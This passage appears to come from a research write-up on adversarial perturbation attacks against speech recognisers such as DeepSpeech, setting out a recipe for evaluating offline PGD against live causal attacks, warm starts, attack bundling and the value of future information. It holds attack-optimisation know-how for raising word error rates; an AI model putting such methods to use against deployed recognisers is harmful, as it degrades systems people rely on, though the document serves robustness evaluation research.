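1. Run the causal attack and save its perturbation for each recording. Check that it meets PGD's bound and changes only the samples that PGD may change.
2. Score this perturbation as step zero.
3. Run PGD from there on the complete recording. Decode a transcript at every step, and keep the perturbation with the highest WER.
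4. Repeat from zero, from several random points and from the outputs of other live attacks.
5. Use ten times as many steps and smaller ones, and try a second loss. Continue until the scores stop rising.
6. For each recording, take the highest WER from all the runs.

Offline PGD can't score lower than the causal attack it starts from, because step zero is one of the steps that can be chosen. The important measure is therefore how far it rises above that score. Choosing the step by its WER is fair, because an offline attacker has both the recording and the transcript. If the recogniser is randomised, the evaluator should score the chosen perturbation again with fresh randomness.

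Starting an attack from an existing perturbation is an established technique. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) starts each FGSM attack from a perturbation saved from an earlier batch or an earlier pass through the data.

Comparing the CTC losses of the existing perturbations would help even before anyone runs a new attack. If PGD reached a higher loss than Semantic Gambit but a lower WER, it maximized the loss well, but CTC loss is a poor proxy for WER and PGD needs a different one. If both its loss and its WER were lower, the search failed, and a better starting point or smaller steps should help.

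The test takes little compute. At the earlier estimate of 0.12 to 0.18 seconds per ten steps on an A100, running 400 steps on each of the 1,850 recordings in the largest setting would take about 2.5 to 3.7 hours, or somewhat more because many recordings are longer than the clips used for that estimate.

### What knowing the future is worth

The value of future information is the best possible offline score minus the best possible causal score. Nobody has measured either. The published scores are lower bounds on both, so their difference can be larger or smaller than the true value.

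Offline PGD's WER minus the predictive network's is 20.7 points on undefended DeepSpeech, 30.3 on the adversarially trained version and −19.0 with the denoiser. The value of information can't be negative, because an attacker can always ignore what they know. The quality of the search must therefore be able to shift these differences by at least 19 points, so the positive figures are unreliable too. A better offline attack would raise them and a better live attack would lower them.

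The positive figures also include the first 2.5 seconds, which the live attack can't reach. Part of the 20.7 points therefore comes from the live attack starting late, rather than from its lack of access to future speech. Running offline PGD only on the speech after the first 2.5 seconds would separate the two effects, as Xie and colleagues did with their fixed window.

A fairer way to measure the value of information is to vary it while keeping the attack the same. Xie and colleagues did this by replacing the forecast with a transcript of the real words. Over the 12 settings, the average WER was 17.4% with the real words and 21.4% with the forecast. Having the exact words gave this generator no advantage, though having the exact sound might.

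Even a perfect offline attack might be a poor guide to what a live attacker can achieve. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) notes that bounds based on perfect information can be weak, and describes how to tighten them by penalising the use of future information. Applying this method to speech would still require solving the offline problem well.

Until someone does, offline PGD's score is best described as the result of the strongest offline perturbation that one search found. Researchers could improve it without running more attacks by keeping the most damaging perturbation for each recording from all the attacks, including live ones, which *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) calls attack bundling. With bundling, the offline score for DeepSpeech behind the denoiser would be at least 47.0% instead of 28.0%.
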